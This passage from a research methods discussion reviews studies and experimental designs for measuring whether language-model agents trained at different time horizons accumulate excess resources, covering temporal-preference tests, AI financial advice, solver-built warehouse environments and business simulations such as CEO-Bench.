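An instruction such as "maximise profit over the next 50 days" does not change the training objective, and it may not change behaviour either. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 still chose the larger sum 47 to 53 per cent of the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Among the 30 models tested, only frontier models, such as Claude models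 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly in 95 to 100 per cent of cases.

An experimenter can use such choices to check whether a model follows the stated horizon before interpreting its purchases. *EconEvals* (2025) measures a model's own patience by repeatedly offering it $100 now or a different sum later and working out the annual interest rate that best fits its answers. A companion test states an interest rate in the prompt and checks whether the model's choices follow it.

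A proper sweep can vary the horizon stated in the prompt if the reward covers the same horizon. The experimenter could train one model on workshop tasks of 10, 20 and 100 turns, stating the length each time and rewarding the model for the profit it earns within that length. All the horizons would then share one set of weights and the same amount of training, although the longer tasks would supply more tokens to learn from.

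### Habits that predate the sweep

A pretrained model may save too much before any of this training begins. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 American adults write prompts asking for advice on spending, saving and investing. They then simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's answers every year from age 22, and compared the results with optimal behaviour in the same economic model.

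The advice implied unusually high patience and often relied on round-number rules. It led people to spend too little of their savings in retirement and to cut their consumption sharply after losing a job, even when they could afford not to. Results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Some of these habits resemble common human financial advice, though the study doesn't establish whether they came from human text or from later training. Either way, the models would already have them when a horizon sweep begins.

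If the sweep changes only γ and not the prompt, the untrained model behaves identically at every setting, so its habits can raise the whole curve but can't create a slope by themselves. If the prompt states the horizon, the untrained model may already gather more when it reads a larger number. The experimenter then has to run the untrained model at every stated horizon and subtract its stock from the trained agent's at the same horizon. The table gives an invented example for the endless workshop, with effective horizons stated in the prompt.

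| Stated horizon (steps) | Optimal stock | Untrained model | Trained model | Excess after training | Change from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 8 | 4 | −12 |
| 20 | 9 | 22 | 14 | 5 | −8 |
| 100 | 49 | 30 | 58 | 9 | +28 |

The excess after training rises from 4 machines at the shortest horizon to 9 at the longest, but the last column suggests that the causes differ. At the shortest horizon, the untrained model owned 16 machines too many. Training removed 12 of them, and the remaining 4 may be left over from the untrained model's habit of owning too many. At the longest horizon, the untrained model owned 19 too few, and training added 28, which left a surplus of 9. That habit can't explain this surplus, because the untrained model didn't have it at the longest horizon.

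Subtraction alone can't show how much of the original habit survives training. To find out, the experimenter could start some runs from a copy of the model first trained to spend freely. If the thrifty and free-spending copies end with the same excess at a given horizon, their starting habits probably don't explain it. The prompt's wording also needs to stay the same except for the horizon, because Choukhmane and colleagues found that a more structured prompt made GPT-5.2 rely less on rules of thumb.

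### Environments built from solved problems

Tasks for language-model agents often have no known optimum, which makes excess stock impossible to calculate. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, avoid this by building each environment backwards:

1. A program draws the numbers for a mathematical problem, such as demand and storage capacity in a warehouse.
2. A solver finds the value of the best policy and the value of a simple default policy.
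3. A language model turns the problem into a realistic scenario with tools, based on a passage from a real document.
4. The agent acts through those tools, and the environment scores it against the stored solution.

The score is one minus normalised regret, clipped to between 0 and 1, with regret normalised against the default policy instead of a random one. The method produced 3,300 environments for 1 to 3 cents each.

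The warehouse version suits a study of accumulation because stock is part of the state. Goods bought early take up space later, and the agent can't recover a missed sale. When Shen, Fan and colleagues wrote the whole problem out, an untrained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 0.98. When it had to manage the warehouse turn by turn, it scored 0.47 even with all the numbers revealed, and 0.45 when it had to discover them. Training raised the last two scores to 0.97 and 0.91. A large stock before training could therefore reflect difficulty carrying out a plan as much as a preference for saving.

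The method needs some changes before it can support a horizon sweep. The stored optimum assumes full information, so when demand is hidden, some of the agent's apparent excess may be sensible caution. The experimenter can show the agent the demand or compute the optimum with a planner that accounts for uncertainty. The solver must also store the range of optimal stock levels, because an agent can hoard considerably and still score near 1.

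Shen, Fan and colleagues trained agents on problems of increasing length, from 6 items over 5 periods to 11 items over 11 periods. The number of items and the horizon changed together, so the comparison can't isolate the horizon's effect. A sweep would keep the same items and numbers, change only the number of periods or the discount factor, and solve each version again.

### Business simulations so far

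As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained language-model agents at several horizons in a business or trading simulation and recorded the resources they held. The closest experiments each lack part of that design.

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave agents $1 million to run a simulated software company and told them to finish with as much cash as possible. In the main experiment, 16 models each completed three 500-day runs. Only three models finished any run with more than $1 million. Claude Fable 5's best run ended with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol's with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8's with $2.4 million. In 50-day runs, no model tested finished above $1 million.

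The strongest models therefore ended with more cash at the longer horizon, but this is weak evidence about acquisitiveness. Cash was the objective, and a longer simulation leaves more time to recover early investments. The models were also following prompts rather than being trained at different horizons. The exact optimum for *CEO-Bench* is unknown, so nobody can say how much cash a perfect agent would hold on a given day. A simple rule-based strategy finished the 500 days with $15.8 million, while a rough upper bound is $2.2 billion.

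Shen, Fan and colleagues used a 365-day online shop as an outside test to compare a model before and after training. The average final balance over five runs rose from about 54,000 to 183,000. But the shop has only one horizon, and the higher balance may simply reflect better management.

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) varies how long the experimenters observe the agents. After two simulated weeks, the agents' wealth rankings were almost the same as at the start (correlation 0.964). In four 12-week runs and one 26-week run, the rankings changed over roughly ten weeks. The agents' objective stayed the same, so the result is a warning about measuring accumulated wealth too early.

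*Theory of Scene* (2026) extends a game about shared resources, such as a fishery, from 12 rounds to 120. Agents using its method kept the fish stock at capacity until the last rounds and then harvested nearly everything. This policy was optimal because the game had a known end and leftover fish were worthless. An experimenter who recorded only the final harvest could easily have mistaken the policy for greed.
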